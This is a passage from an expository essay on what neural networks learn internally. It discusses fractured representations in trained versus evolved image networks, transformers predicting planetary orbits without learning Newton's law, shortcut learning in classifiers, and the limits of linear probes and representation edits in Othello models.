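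In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. Varying single weights in the evolved network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while doing so in the trained network distorted the skull. The researchers call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another.

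Two networks that compute the same function can learn different things from the same new example. One network could compute 5|x| as w|x|, with w = 5, and another as a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0), with a = b = 5. If we train both on x = 1 with a target of 6, the first changes w to 6 and also gives 6 at x = −1. The second changes only a, so it still gives 5 there. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the general point in causal terms, that two representations can agree on all the observed data and disagree once somebody intervenes.

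The experiment has several weaknesses, and Kumar and colleagues discuss most of them. The networks are tiny and draw one image each. A network trained on many skulls might be forced to represent symmetry once, but nobody has tested this. The evidence from large models is thin. For example, GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The researchers reply that a model can give correct answers and still be fractured inside. That is true, but it means correct answers can't count against their hypothesis.

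Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to display. They say they tried to show both networks at their best while keeping the selection representative, and they published all the others. They analysed two more Picbreeder images the same way, and an earlier study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues had found similar order in many of the site's networks. The trained network might also look orderly if we considered combinations of units instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this, and also changed the weights in random directions, but the trained network still looked disordered.

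The cause of the difference is less clear. The two searches differed in their algorithm, whether they had a fixed target, whether the network grew along the way, and whether people guided them. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it produced more bloated networks than the originals. A fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent. Visitors to the site had also selected symmetric images long before the skull appeared, so much of the order may come from human choices.

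### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict data accurately also learns the laws behind the data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

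Good predictions alone don't show that a model has learned Newtonian mechanics. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits well by treating them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton derived them from a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that how a learner extrapolates from a few examples reveals its assumptions. They made 100 small datasets whose targets were simple functions of the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics, such as relative position and velocity, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. They then compared each copy's extrapolations with those of a learner that received these quantities directly. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different physical states, and different predictions for similar states.

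The researchers then trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of predictions, to find the law its predictions followed. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One formula, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), didn't include distance at all. When the researchers applied the same search to a simple learner that was given the true state, the search found Newton's law all five times.

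Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The experiment clearly shows that the model predicted forces poorly, but it is weaker evidence for five separate laws, because a formula search can give unstable results when the predictions are inaccurate.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The models seem to have learned mainly the distinctions they needed to predict the next move. They had also learned something more general, since a transformer trained on moves reached 95.6% accuracy on the new task of deciding which colour had more pieces, compared with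 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit model failed partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a transformer could use, and tested how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal activity, measured by R², where 1 means perfect recovery.

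| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The transformer came to resemble a Keplerian model when given a long history and a Newtonian model when given a short one. Its predictions were more accurate with the long history, so selecting for the best approximation would have favoured the Keplerian model.

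A network given only a planet's last two positions may almost have to compute the force to predict the next one. For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1, and is observed every 0.2 units of time. After moving from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0), it would reach (1.02, 0.20) if it continued in a straight line, but it actually reaches (0.98, 0.20). The difference of 0.04 points towards the sun and equals the acceleration times the squared time step. The network has to compute this correction to predict well.

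Liu's group also made the task easier by using one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on position. They chose a history of two positions because they knew Newton's laws require only two. The result is good evidence that the architecture influences which account of the orbits a network learns, but a researcher who didn't already know the law would have had less reason to choose that architecture.

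### Shortcuts and ignored features

Critics of machine learning often warn that it picks up spurious correlations, such as the arm that DeepDream attached to every dumbbell. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning" for rules that work on ordinary test examples but fail under other conditions. A network might recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, and miss a cow on a beach. They argued that the data make a shortcut available, but whether a network learns it also depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

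In the same year, Harshay Shah and colleagues showed how strongly networks can prefer an easy rule. They joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the category. When they shuffled the digits between test images, the trained networks' accuracy fell to about chance, but shuffling the photographs had almost no effect. In artificial datasets, networks preferred the simpler feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better. The bias towards simple functions, which helps networks generalise in many of the earlier experiments, reduced their accuracy here.

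A likely reason is that the easy feature leaves little error for the other feature to correct. Once the network uses the digits to give the training examples high scores, the gradients are tiny, and the photographs can barely affect training. The light in the conditioning example gained no strength for the same reason.

Later evidence suggests that networks don't always ignore the harder feature. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson studied bird classifiers, using one dataset in which about 95% of waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Networks trained in the ordinary way often misclassified the exceptions. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on a small set of images in which the background didn't predict the bird. This made the networks about as reliable on the exceptions as the best specialised methods, so the earlier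 layers must already have represented the birds themselves. Training may have produced these representations because the background was sometimes misleading, whereas the digit in Shah's joined images always predicted the label.

These results support the critics' warning that networks can rely on the wrong correlation. However, the digits and the vehicles were equally correlated with the labels, so we need the networks' inductive bias to explain why they relied on the digits.

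### Structure that a network contains but doesn't use

The bird classifiers also show how inspecting a network can mislead. Researchers often fit a probe, such as the linear formulas that Liu and colleagues used for the orbits. A probe for the type of bird would have worked well on the original classifiers, even though their answers depended heavily on the background.

Vafa and colleagues object to standard probes because a probe can't show which quantities a network uses when the network's activity contains enough information to recover several. In Liu and colleagues' transformer with the long history, probes recovered both the ellipse and, less accurately, the force. An orbit's shape and the planet's position determine the force in their simulations, so a probe could recover the force fairly well even from a network that used only the ellipse.

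A large enough linear probe can appear to find a map where there is none. If every bin has a random code of 768 numbers, the probe can usually fit any coordinates for up to 768 bins. Vafa's model had 7,000 bins, which rules out such a trivial fit. A probe can also score low on a quantity that the network does store, because the network may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In Othello, for example, probes give different results depending on whether researchers describe the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent.

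A stronger test is to change the structure and see whether the output changes accordingly. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited an Othello model's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The model therefore used that representation to predict moves, although this doesn't guarantee that it would rely on the board when learning a new task. Editing the force representation in Liu's short-history transformer in the same way would test whether the transformer's predictions depend on that representation.
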